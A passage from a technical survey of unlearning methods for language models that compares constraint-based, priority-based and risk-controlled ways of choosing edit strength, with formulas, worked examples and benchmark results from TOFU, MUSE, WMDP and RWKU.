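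Normalization also discards any weight the user gives to either loss. If a hospital multiplies the retain loss by ten because retained medical knowledge matters ten times as much to it, g_R/‖g_R‖ stays the same. The learning rate also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. NGDiff would therefore make the same edit for the hospital as for a company that cared only about deletion.

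### Turning retention into a limit

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, ask the user for a limit instead of a weight. Their method minimizes the forget loss on the condition that the retain loss stays at or below

ε = (1 + α) × the original model's retain loss

where α > 0 is the allowed relative increase. They argue that the usual weighted sum wastes effort on lowering a retain loss that is already low, when keeping it there would be enough.

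A *primal-dual* algorithm enforces the limit. It takes a step to reduce L_forget + λ(L_retain − ε), then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(L_retain − ε))

If the original retain loss is 0.50 and α is 0.1, the limit is 0.55. With λ = 1 and η_λ = 0.5, a retain loss of 0.75 raises λ to 1.10, and a loss of 0.45 lowers it to 0.95. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the retain loss is above the limit. It can fall to zero when the loss is below the limit, and the retain loss then has no effect on training. To save computation, the algorithm begins with a few passes through the data at a fixed λ.

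If both losses were convex functions of the model's outputs and training could reach any such outputs, the final λ would equal the amount the forget loss could fall per unit that ε is loosened. Real networks don't meet these conditions, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, so the algorithm is designed to meet the limit but isn't guaranteed to.

They also replace the forget loss with the squared gap between the highest score the model gives to any next word and the average score over all words. This loss reaches zero when every word is equally likely, so it has an end point, unlike the sign-reversed loss. The table gives their results for forgetting 10 percent of the TOFU authors. Utility measures retained ability, and forget success combines three measures of how little the model reveals about the forgotten authors.

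| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Forget success | Forget success, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.914 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.960 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.933 | 0.670 |

Retention held up well, but three of the four edits removed far more than retraining would have. The limit covers only one side, so nothing stops the forgetting when it reaches the retrained model's level. Another language model also rated the answers as less fluent. The edited models often produced incoherent text about the forgotten authors, which makes it harder to hide that a deletion took place.

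The limit protected retained knowledge less well on MUSE's news articles. With the limit, Llama-2-7B's score on questions about retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five methods compared, though this method also forgot the most. With Llama-2-13B, plain gradient difference at λ = 1 did slightly better than the limit on both goals, scoring 0.488 against 0.452 on retained articles and 0.287 against 0.289 on forgotten ones, where lower is better. All the competing methods ran at λ = 1, so the experiments don't show whether a limit is better than a well-tuned weight.

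Like the error budget for steering, a limit on the average retain loss can also miss the loss of a single neighbor.

### Forgetting first or retention first

BLUR and a method called SAGO give priority to opposite goals. BLUR, which Reisizadeh and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026, is a *bi-level* method. Its lower level finds all the models that minimize the forget loss, and its upper level picks the one among them with the lowest retain loss. Forgetting therefore takes priority, even though it is the lower level. Reisizadeh and colleagues justify this order by citing privacy law and similar duties, under which incomplete removal is unacceptable. They say they found the reverse order a poor choice conceptually and numerically, but they report no numbers for it.

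In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat retention as the primary task and allow forgetting only under a "do-no-harm constraint".

Let f and r be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss, where training now tries to lower both. BLUR moves the weights against

u = γf + r − (f·r/‖f‖²)f

The last term removes from r everything that lies along f, so a small step always lowers the forget loss by ηγ‖f‖², whatever the retain data require. (This γ sets the amount of forgetting per step and is unrelated to those in CARE and the proposed floor.)

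Xiao and colleagues test two rules. PCGrad, an older technique for training on several tasks, removes the part of f that opposes r and then adds r. SAGO compares the signs of f and r for each weight in the model. It uses f where the signs match and r where they are opposite, so no weight moves against the retain gradient.

For a model with two weights, suppose f = (3, 2) and r = (−3, 1). With every multiplier set to 1, the rules change the losses as follows, per unit of learning rate:

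| Rule | Update direction | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 3) | falls by 6 | falls by 3 |
| BLUR | (1.6, 4.1) | falls by 13 | rises by 0.8 |
| PCGrad | (−2.1, 3.7) | falls by 1.1 | falls by 10 |
| SAGO | (−3, 2) | rises by 5 | falls by 11 |

BLUR allows damage to retained knowledge, and SAGO can undo some of the forgetting. In practice, models trained with SAGO still forget, because the forget and retain gradients point in the same direction for many of a large model's weights. Over 100 steps on WMDP's cybersecurity material, the cosine similarity between SAGO's updates and the forget gradient averaged 0.17, compared with 0.50 for gradient difference.

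#### What happened when forgetting came first

On TOFU, when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 10 percent of the authors, BLUR with the NPO loss scored 0.91 on similarity to the retrained model, compared with 0.08 for plain NPO. Utility fell from 0.60 to 0.55. On MUSE's news articles, BLUR eliminated verbatim recall and scored 46.7 on retained articles, down from 55.2 but still the best of the methods compared. Its privacy score was 109.5, where zero would match the retrained model, so an outsider could still tell that the model had seen the articles.

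Giving forgetting priority didn't make the forgetting last. After brief retraining on 600 forgotten samples, BLUR's verbatim recall rose from 0 to 48.4, not far below the original model's 58.4. Plain NPO did worse, with recall reaching 56.6.

The results were also sensitive to γ. The score on questions about forgotten articles was 29.0 at the chosen setting of γ = 1.0. Raising γ should strengthen forgetting and so lower this score, but the score rose to 46.7 at γ = 1.1, then fell to 22.1 at γ = 1.2. These jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs, or small interactions with other settings, affect the outcome as much as the order of priority does.

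A strict order has a deeper problem because no model can minimize NPO's forget loss. The loss approaches zero as the forbidden answers become less likely, but it would reach zero only if their probability were exactly zero, which a language model never assigns. BLUR's upper level therefore has no minimizers to choose from. Following the rule literally would mean increasing forgetting forever and never getting to retention. Only γ, the learning rate and the number of steps prevent this, and they are ordinary strength settings.

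#### What happened when retention came first

Xiao and colleagues tested their rules on WMDP and on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. For RWKU, they trained Llama-3-8B to forget 50 people, used Wikipedia passages about 50 others as the retain set, and tested it on held-out neighbors of the forgotten people. The table shows results with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. Biology and MMLU scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the last two columns measure overlap with the correct answers from 0 to 100.

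| Edit | WMDP biology | MMLU | Forgotten people | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

On the biology task, SAGO preserved nearly all of the general knowledge that the plain sum destroyed, though its forgetting was about two points weaker. But the neighbor score still fell by a third, and with two other forget losses SAGO left it at only 32.1 and 41.7. The do-no-harm condition applies to the retain gradient of the current batch, so it doesn't cover a neighbor missing from the retain set. Even for retained text, it holds only for small steps.

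#### The evidence doesn't settle the order

Both teams edited Zephyr-7B to remove the same hazardous biology knowledge. Xiao and colleagues report that BLUR with the RMU loss reduced biology accuracy to 27.6 percent and left MMLU at 53.5, while SAGO with gradient ascent reached 26.0 percent and 54.1. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who developed BLUR, report 26.9 percent and 57.0 for it with the same RMU loss. If we use their figure, BLUR retained more general knowledge than SAGO. The unedited model's MMLU was 58.1 in one study and 59.8 in the other, so the setups differ and neither comparison is decisive.

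The choice of forget loss mattered more than this disagreement. BLUR's MMLU was 48.4 with NPO and 57.0 with RMU.

The declared order of the goals also had little influence on how much each method removed. Both teams tuned their settings, and both ended near the 25 percent that guessing would give. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the weights on the two gradients between 0.1 and 1 when necessary to match the forgetting of other methods. Tuning the weights of a retention-first rule to reach a given level of forgetting in effect makes that level the target, and the order affects only how training reaches it.

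### Specifying the gain at each step

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU), which lets the user specify a minimum improvement in either forgetting or retention, but not both. HAMU-Q requires the forget error to rise by at least Q at each step and then minimizes the harm to retention. HAMU-U requires the retain error to fall by at least U and then maximizes forgetting.

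In the notation used for NGDiff, HAMU-Q solves a small problem at every step: minimize g_R·Δ subject to g_F·Δ ≥ Q and ‖Δ‖ ≤ R, where Δ is the change in weights and R the maximum step length. If an ordinary training step on the retain set already raises the forget error by Q, HAMU-Q takes that step. Otherwise the solution is

Δ = (Q/‖g_F‖²)g_F − √(R² − Q²/‖g_F‖²) · g_⊥/‖g_⊥‖

where g_⊥ is the part of g_R perpendicular to g_F. The first term goes just far enough to gain Q, and the second spends the rest of the step on retention in directions that leave the forget error alone.

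The *hardness* of a case is the dot product g_R·g_F, which is large when the forget and retain data push the weights in similar directions. Above a certain hardness, every step that gains Q must damage retention, and HAMU-Q stops. With both gradients at length 1 and Q = R/2, which matches the default settings, this happens when the angle between the gradients is below 30 degrees. HAMU-Q is the only method here with a rule for stopping when the next step isn't worth taking, but the rule allows no harm to retention, however small.

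Chen and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied how much the forget set resembled the rest of the data, and measured hardness rose with the resemblance (correlation 0.99). When the forget set was one whole class, gradient difference, like HAMU, improved on both goals. When three quarters of it came from a mixture of classes, only HAMU noticeably improved on one goal without hurting the other. When the forget set was a random sample of all classes, every method failed.

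They also ran a version of TOFU on Llama-2-7B, with these results for accuracy at predicting the next token:

| Edit | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Training on the retain set only | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Gradient difference | 76.9% | 48.5% |
| HAMU-Q | 97.6% | 75.4% |
| HAMU-U | 93.1% | 66.3% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that only HAMU improved on both goals. But HAMU-Q removed far less than gradient difference, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do less damage if both removed the same amount. The gain on retained authors is also smaller than the gain from further training on the retain set alone.

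The total gain depends on the number of steps as well as the gain specified for each step. In the photograph experiments, smaller batches meant more steps in each pass through the data. With batches of 128, HAMU-Q reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and left accuracy on the retained data at 72.7 percent. With batches of 2,048, accuracy was 58.8 percent on the forgotten class and 86.2 percent on the retained data. Batch size, which engineers often set to fit the available memory, therefore also affected how strongly the method removed the class.

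### The price inside each rule

Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate their strict order with a one-dimensional example. The forget loss is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is lowest everywhere between −1 and 1, and the retain loss is (θ − 2)². Putting forgetting first means minimizing the retain loss within that range, which gives θ = 1. They say that adding the losses with an arbitrary weight on the forget loss isn't equivalent. That is true for weights below 1, but any weight of 1 or more gives the same answer as the strict order.

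A finite weight is enough here because the forget loss has a sharp corner at 1. If the forget loss were the smooth function θ², the strict order would give θ = 0, while a weight of w would give θ = 2/(1 + w). Even a weight of 99 leaves θ at 0.02, and no finite weight brings it to zero. Anyone who adopts a strict order in that case accepts any amount of damage to retained knowledge to remove the smallest remaining trace of the target.

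Setting a limit also implies a weight on removal relative to preservation. In the earlier loss, a(1 − s)² + bρ²s², that weight is a/b, s is the realized fraction and ρ is the spillover ratio. A rule that picks s implies a/b = ρ²s/(1 − s). The table gives s, followed by the implied a/b, for three amounts of spillover.

| Rule | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting strictly first | 1, infinite | 1, infinite | 1, infinite |
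| Remove at least 60 percent | 0.60, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.38 | 0.60, 6.0 |
| Neighbors move at most 0.2 | 0.80, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.17 | 0.10, 0.44 |
| Retention strictly first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second rule gives removal 64 times as much weight when ρ is 2 as when it is 0.25, even if the three concepts are equally dangerous. The third rule's weights vary less, but they don't reflect the importance of the concepts either. The last row is zero because only the strength can vary in this simple model. A real network can also change in other directions, so SAGO can remove something without opposing the retain gradient.

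Fixed limits make sense when the harm has a threshold, as in the earlier example of hazardous knowledge, or when a contract requires a product to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. When harm grows gradually, a stated weight would represent it better, because a fixed limit can make one model acceptable and another unacceptable even though they barely differ.

None of these methods estimates how much an error would harm the people affected. Entesari and colleagues have the user set how much the retain loss may increase, and Chen and colleagues have the user set the gain per step. The two priority rules require an order and a set of multipliers. NGDiff has no such setting, but equalizing the gradients is also a decision about how to weigh errors, and the user can't change it. The limit on retain loss is probably the easiest of these to explain to someone outside the team, provided that it applies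 to harms people care about and that someone checks that the finished model meets it.

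## Choosing a strength by a tested risk limit

A finished model can meet a limit on a few hundred test prompts by luck and then exceed it in use. Risk-control methods account for this. The engineer states the largest tolerable rate of each error, instead of minimizing a combined loss, and measures several settings on fresh prompts. A setting is acceptable only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it exceeds a limit.

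### Learn then Test, step by step

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general procedure designed for choosing settings that adjust a fixed model's outputs, such as a classifier's cutoff for reporting a label. It works equally well for choosing among edited models, as long as nobody used the test prompts to make them.

Suppose a team has edited a model at 20 strengths and wants the target to leak in at most 1 percent of responses to prompts about it. Before testing, the team sets δ, the largest acceptable chance of approving a strength that breaks this limit, to 5 percent. For each strength, the null hypothesis is that the leak rate is above 1 percent, so the team treats the strength as unsafe until the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis.

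The team then runs the same n prompts through every edited model and counts the leaks. If a model leaks k times, its p-value is the probability of k or fewer leaks when the true leak rate is exactly 1 percent. With no leaks, the p-value is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. So about 300 independent prompts without a leak support a leak rate under 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Testing 20 settings gives the team 20 chances to approve one wrongly. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.0025. A setting now needs 597 leak-free prompts to pass. The p-values may depend on one another because all 20 models answered the same prompts, but the correction is still valid.

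| Leaks observed | Prompts needed, one setting | Prompts needed, 20 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,009 |

With probability at least 95 percent over the draw of the test prompts, every setting that passes meets the limit. The team can therefore choose any passing setting, even if it uses the same data to choose. For example, it could pick the one that damaged neighbors least, although the guarantee wouldn't cover that measurement of damage.

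A team that uses these minimum numbers will reject many settings that meet the risk limit. With 597 prompts, a setting whose true leak rate is 0.5 percent has only a 5 percent chance of producing no leaks, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent has a 55 percent chance. With 3,000 prompts, the test allows up to 15 leaks, and the setting with a rate of 0.5 percent passes 57 percent of the time. A team with a small test set will therefore tend to choose much stronger edits than the limit requires, and these do more damage to neighbors.

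The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. If the leak rate is exactly 1 percent, someone who tries 299 independent prompts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one leak. To limit an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 5 percent chance of getting any leak, the leak rate would have to be about 0.005 percent. Showing that for a single setting would take about 58,000 leak-free prompts, which might be affordable with automated grading but not with expert grading.

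### Testing in a fixed order

A team can avoid most of the extra testing that the Bonferroni correction requires if it knows roughly which settings are safest. In *fixed sequence testing*, the team chooses an order before seeing the test data, tests each setting at the full 5 percent level, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe setting only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. If the team starts with the strongest edit, 299 leak-free prompts per setting are enough, however many settings there are.

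The guarantee holds whatever order the strengths are tested in, but a bad order can stop the search too early. Leakage doesn't always fall as strength rises. When Reisizadeh and colleagues raised BLUR's γ from 1.0 to 1.1, the score on forgotten articles rose by more than half. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points and divide δ among them. Three starting points would require 408 leak-free prompts.

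### Two limits at once

A removal edit needs a limit on damage as well as one on leakage. The null hypothesis for a setting is that it exceeds at least one of these limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues test this by calculating a p-value for each limit and using the larger one, with no further correction for the number of limits.

Suppose a team tests four strengths on 1,000 prompts about the target and 1,000 about its neighbors. It allows leaks on up to 2 percent of the target prompts and spoiled answers on up to 10 percent of the neighbor prompts. With δ at 5 percent, each p-value must be at most 0.0125.

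| Strength | Leaks | p-value | Spoiled answers | p-value | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.99 | 22 | <0.001 | no |
| 2 | 14 | 0.10 | 48 | <0.001 | no |
| 3 | 6 | <0.001 | 69 | <0.001 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | <0.001 | 112 | 0.90 | no |

Strength 2 met both limits in the sample, but 14 leaks is not far enough below the expected 20 to rule out luck. Someone minimizing a weighted sum might choose any of the four strengths, depending on the weights. With separate limits, too much damage rules out a strength, however well it removes the concept.

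Acceptable settings will often lie in the middle of the range, as in this example. A fixed sequence that began with the strongest edit would fail its first test and stop, because that edit damages neighbors too much, so the team should start near its best guess.

Some losses can take any value from 0 to 1, such as the share of a protected passage that the model reproduces. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more general p-value. If R̂ is the average loss on n prompts and t is the limit, with R̂ no larger than t, the p-value is the smaller of

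exp(−n · h(R̂, t)) and e · P(Bin(n, t) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉)

Here Bin(n, t) is the number of successes in n trials with probability t, and h(R̂, t) is R̂ · log(R̂/t) + (1 − R̂) · log((1 − R̂)/(1 − t)). The test works only for bounded losses. If one request in 10,000 caused a loss of a million, the true average loss would be at least 100, but a test with 299 prompts would miss that request 97 percent of the time.

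### When no setting passes

If no setting passes, the procedure returns nothing. The method may be unable to meet the limits, perhaps because the target overlaps too much with its neighbors. The grid may have skipped the right strength. Or the test may have been too small, since 200 prompts are too few to show that any setting's leak rate is below 1 percent.

The horse experiment illustrates two of these reasons. Suppose the limits were leaks in 10 percent of indirect prompts and a 25 percent loss of accuracy on neighbors. ESD would have failed because it leaked far too often, and STEREO because it did far too much damage. Even STEREO's leak rate of 7.5 percent wouldn't have passed the test if it comes from 200 pictures, like ESD's, because the p-value would be about 0.14.

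A larger set of fresh prompts would help in the last case, and a different method or a finer grid might help in the others. Loosening the limits after seeing the results and then reusing the same data would invalidate the guarantee.

The team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if no strength passes. When a medical classifier gives no answer, a doctor can look at the case instead. But if the team doesn't choose an edit, it is left with the original model, which still has the target concept. For hazardous knowledge, the fallback would have to be another safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks the topic, or not releasing the model.

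### A cheaper guarantee about the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that needs less data. If B is the largest possible loss, the method picks the weakest setting for which

(total loss on n prompts + B)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit

which amounts to assuming the worst about the next request. For leaks, B is 1. With a limit of 1 percent, 99 leak-free prompts are enough, and 999 prompts allow nine leaks. Learn then Test would allow only four leaks in 999 prompts, even for a single setting.

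The guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits the expected loss averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The setting chosen from any one set can exceed the limit. In an experiment on finding polyps in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10 percent on the share of polyp pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured rate averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have been above 10 percent in many splits. That may be acceptable to a company that edits hundreds of concepts, because its errors average out. Someone making a single edit to remove pathogen knowledge would probably want the stronger guarantee.

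The method also requires that each prompt's loss never rise as strength increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can be almost as large as B, whatever the limit. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stronger one. This restores the guarantee but may require a very strong edit if leakage is erratic. Damage to neighbors usually rises with strength, so one search of this kind can't limit both leakage and damage.

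### Defining unlearning by its outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, propose making such limits the definition of unlearning. A grading function scores each output, and an output is *admissible* if its score reaches a cutoff. An unlearning method then has to satisfy

P(admissible | retained data) ≥ 1 − α

P(inadmissible | forgotten data) ≥ β

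with α no larger than β. If admissible means correct, α = 0.05 and β = 0.99 require the model to answer at least 95 percent of retained questions correctly and at most 1 percent of forgotten ones. The definition doesn't mention a retrained model, and it leaves open whether the developer edits weights, steers activations or filters outputs.

Alkhatib and colleagues name Learn then Test as a way to certify the two limits but don't run it on an unlearned model. They suggest choosing the cutoff to meet α and β. A team choosing a strength should instead fix the cutoff and vary the edit, because changing the cutoff changes what counts as a correct answer but leaves the model unchanged.

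The definition also handles the harms that motivate it poorly, because it uses the same grading function for the retained and forgotten data. This works for correctness. But if the function scored how harmless an output is, the second condition would require harmful outputs on at least 99 percent of the forgotten data, and reversing the scale would require them on the retained data instead. Toxicity, privacy and copyright therefore need one function for the target and another for what the model should keep, which is easy to add.

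### Is the retrained model the right standard?

Alkhatib and colleagues make three arguments against judging an unlearned model by how close it is to a model retrained without the forgotten data. One is that models with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which moved each model's full weight vector by at most 2 percent of its length. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

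This is a good argument against measuring distance between weights, but it doesn't undermine the formal definition they criticize, which compares probabilities. For any set of models, the chance that unlearning produces a member is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus a small allowance. For example, the set could be all models that leak more than 1 percent of the time. If retraining produces such a model 2 percent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the allowance is 0.001, then unlearning produces one at most 2.3 percent of the time. Such a certificate limits outputs, but only relative to a retrained model whose behavior someone still has to measure. TOFU and MUSE, the benchmarks that use retrained models, also compare outputs instead of weights.

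Another argument is that a developer can forge proof of unlearning. Earlier work showed that different data can produce the same sequence of weight updates, so a training log that omits someone's data proves little. A claim about outputs is easier to audit, because anyone with suitable test questions can check it. This is a strong reason to prefer output tests as evidence, but matching a retrained model could still be the right goal.

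The strongest argument is that a retrained model may still do what people object to. CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs, draws recognizable pictures of SpongeBob, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. Alkhatib and colleagues say some of those photographs probably contained features of the characters, which weakens the example somewhat. But a developer asked to delete the studios' own images would find none in the training data, and the generator would still draw the characters. Alkhatib and colleagues also cite a language model that was edited to forget Harry Potter but retains the word "Quaffle". That example shows incomplete unlearning and isn't evidence about retraining.

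They answer three objections to their proposal:

- Privacy law often concerns how a company used someone's data, which no output test can settle. They reply that unlearning has other purposes too, and that separate research should address what the weights reveal.
- Someone has to specify the grading function in advance. They reply that this makes the intended harm explicit, whereas comparison with a retrained model leaves it hidden.
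- Test prompts may differ from real or hostile ones. They accept this as a real limitation and point to statistical methods that adjust for such differences.

When a person wants their data out of a model, a model retrained without that data is still a relevant standard, because removing too much can also expose the deletion. It is a poor standard for a cartoon character or a weapon, where the output itself is the harm. Output limits also apply only to the model as tested. After brief further training, the BLUR model regained most of its verbatim recall, and a certificate issued before that training wouldn't have covered the result.

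### Conformal unlearning

Alkhatib and colleagues present an earlier proposal, *Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025), as a special case of their definition. It applies to classifiers that output a set of possible labels instead of one. *Conformal prediction* determines how large the sets must be. It computes 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label for each of n calibration examples, and takes roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a cutoff. Each set includes every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If new cases resemble the calibration examples, the set contains the correct label at least 95 percent of the time.

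Conformal unlearning calls an output admissible if the prediction set contains the correct label. A good edit should keep the correct label in the set for retained images and exclude it for forgotten ones. Excluding it is called *miscoverage*.

Retraining can do badly on this test. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, retraining cut accuracy on forgotten images from 84 percent to 33 percent but barely changed miscoverage. Alkhatib and colleagues list miscoverage as 0.06 before and 0.08 after, in rows marked as percentages. These are probably fractions, meaning 6 and 8 percent, because the sets were built to miss the right label about 5 percent of the time, and *Conformal Unlearning* reports a similar 0.09 for a retrained model in a table of fractions. On either reading, the retrained model's first guess was usually wrong, but its set nearly always contained the right label.

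Alkhatib and colleagues call this "fake conformal unlearning". Their method, EFFACE, trains the model to leave the correct label out of the set for forgotten images and include it for retained ones. They removed five of 100 clusters of similar images from a classifier and compared EFFACE with two older methods. AMN trains on random labels for the forgotten images, and SCRUB pushes the predictions for them away from the original model's. The table shows results on new images, in percent. The label columns count only images whose set had at most 50 of the 100 labels.

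| Model | Forgotten: accuracy | Forgotten: label excluded | Retained: accuracy | Retained: label included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 2 | 91.5 | 98 |
| AMN | 27.0 | 21 | 88.9 | 98 |
| SCRUB | 42.1 | 35 | 89.4 | 99 |
| EFFACE | 6.6 | 79 | 85.6 | 100 |

EFFACE removed the most by either measure, but it lost about six points of accuracy on retained images while the inclusion rate rose to 100 percent. A larger set is more likely to contain the right label, so this damage wouldn't violate a limit on inclusion alone. *Conformal Unlearning* defines a version of the two conditions that counts only small sets, but as the table shows, a cap of 50 labels is too loose to reveal the problem.

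High miscoverage is also a strange definition of forgetting. A model that has no information about an image and lists 20 of 100 labels will include the right one 20 percent of the time by chance. A model that excludes it 99 percent of the time must still have information about which label is right. This creates the same privacy problem as an unusually high error on deleted text.

The two limits can also conflict. If a share π of the calibration cases comes from the forgotten group, conformal prediction's overall guarantee implies

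β ≤ α/π

With α = 0.05, β can be at most 0.5 when a tenth of the data is forgotten. Calibrating only on retained data would avoid this cap, and output limits with a fixed grading function don't have it. The method is also meant for groups of records with something in common, such as a class or a topic, so it doesn't cover a request to delete a few unrelated records.

Conformal prediction guarantees the overall inclusion rate, but no theorem guarantees that EFFACE will reach a chosen β, so a team would still have to test that on fresh examples.

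### Does FROC's bound apply?

*FROC* (Framework with Risk-Optimized Control; Goh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the language of risk limits to choosing unlearning settings for language models. It gives each setting a risk score, computes an upper bound, and lists the settings whose bound is below the user's limit. The list can't replace the tests above, because the bound doesn't fit the score.

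For each setting, FROC computes a forgetting score s and a damage score r:

s = log(forget loss) + (best forget accuracy − forget accuracy)

r = log(retain loss/lowest retain loss) + (best retain accuracy − retain accuracy)

"Best" means the highest accuracy among the settings under comparison. The combined risk is

w_f · softplus(α̂ − s) + w_u · softplus(r)

where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large z. The number α̂ acts as the target for forgetting. Goh and colleagues set both weights to 1 in their experiments and say that users can change them.

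Those equal weights set trade-offs that few users would recognize as their own. When both softplus terms are large, doubling the retain loss roughly cancels the benefit of doubling the forget loss. Within r, a fall in retained accuracy from 90 to 20 percent counts about as much as doubling the retain loss.

The bound takes an average risk R̂ from N reference examples and returns the largest true average that the data can't rule out, using the same function h as Learn then Test. It also requires losses to lie between 0 and 1. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses the bound to certify language models that look up documents, and defines risk so that it stays within that range.

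FROC's risk has no upper limit. Suppose the target is 2 and a setting has s = 1.5, a retain loss twice the lowest and a retained accuracy 10 points below the best. Its risk is then 0.97 + 1.17 = 2.14, and the formula for h requires the logarithm of a negative number. The risk also can't be close to zero, because r is never negative and softplus(r) is therefore at least log 2, or 0.69. Yet Goh and colleagues report near-zero risk for some settings, so they must have rescaled the score or calculated something else.

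Capping or rescaling the score wouldn't be enough, because its inputs are averages for a whole setting. The bound requires a separate loss for each reference example, and *FROC* doesn't define one. The scores also depend on the best setting in the comparison, so adding a candidate can change the risk of all the others. *FROC* uses α̂ for both the target inside the risk and the bound calculated from that risk, so the definition is circular unless these are meant to be different numbers. The reference set excludes the forget set, so it can't provide fresh evidence about leakage.

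Even with valid losses, *FROC*'s conclusion wouldn't follow. The formula bounds the average loss, but *FROC* takes the result to mean that at least a fraction 1 − δ of individual cases fall below the bound. If half of 1,000 examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1, the average is 0.5 and the bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.53, but only half of the cases fall below it, not 95 percent. Kang and colleagues write their bound in the same form, though their calculation also concerns an average.

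Goh and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They say they don't treat the inequality as a formal guarantee, and they leave provable guarantees to future work. But elsewhere they state that it holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" and describe the risks as rigorously controlled.

Their experiments also raise doubts about the score as a practical guide. They tested gradient ascent on the forget set, alone and with two ways of protecting retained text, on LLaMA3.1-8B, RedPajama-7B and AmberChat. The evaluation used 12,000 samples, half to forget and half to retain. As the combined risk rose, accuracy fell on both halves, but faster on the forgotten one. The settings with the lowest risk therefore forgot least, so a user who picked the lowest score would tend to get the weakest edit.

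Goh and colleagues say that a larger reference set reduces the risk, but then describe a plot in which it increases the risk. With the average loss held at 0.1, a valid bound would fall from about 0.18 with 100 examples to about 0.12 with 1,000.

A team could keep FROC's idea of a table that matches settings to risk limits, but calculate the table differently. The team would define a leak and a spoiled answer as yes-or-no events, count them on separate sets of fresh prompts, and apply Learn then Test with a limit for each. This would remove the weights, the softplus terms and the need to bound an open-ended score. The team would still have to decide how many leaks and how many spoiled answers to tolerate.

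## How validation can select the wrong strength

The tests above start from a list of candidate strengths, and most teams narrow that list by validation. The standard form, *cross-validation*, splits the data into several parts, say five. For each candidate strength, the team fits a model on four parts, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. It then picks the strength with the lowest average error and fits the final model on all the data. Trying 20 strengths this way takes 100 edits, so a team may use a single validation set instead. Either way, a sound choice depends on conditions that concept removal often breaks: the test cases must be independent, not overlap with the training data and resemble future requests, and the score must measure the harm the team wants to avoid.

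### Many prompts about few facts

Questions about the same concept tend to leak together or hold together, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would. If n prompts come in clusters of m, and the correlation within a cluster is r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent prompts. Take 500 prompts about 25 concepts, 20 for each, with a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is 500/6.7, or about 75. At a measured leak rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is then 6.8 percentage points instead of 2.6. More prompts about the same 25 concepts barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 25/0.3, or 83. Spreading the 500 prompts over 250 concepts would raise it to 385.

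A random split adds a second problem, because different wordings of the same question can end up on both sides. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on facts about invented people, each stated in a single sentence. The probability that the model completed a fact correctly averaged 0.95 for the training sentence and 0.47 for a rewording it hadn't seen. An edit could stop the model from reciting the training sentence but still let it state the fact in other words, and validation with the original sentence wouldn't reveal this.

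What to hold out depends on the purpose of the edit. If a team is asked to delete 25 facts, it has to train on all 25, so it can hold out only wordings and types of question. For hazardous biology, the forget set is a sample from a much larger body of knowledge, so the team should hold out whole facts or topics to see whether the removal extends to them. To choose a default strength for future edits, the team has to hold out whole concepts, because every future target will be new.

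### Neighbors that can't show the damage

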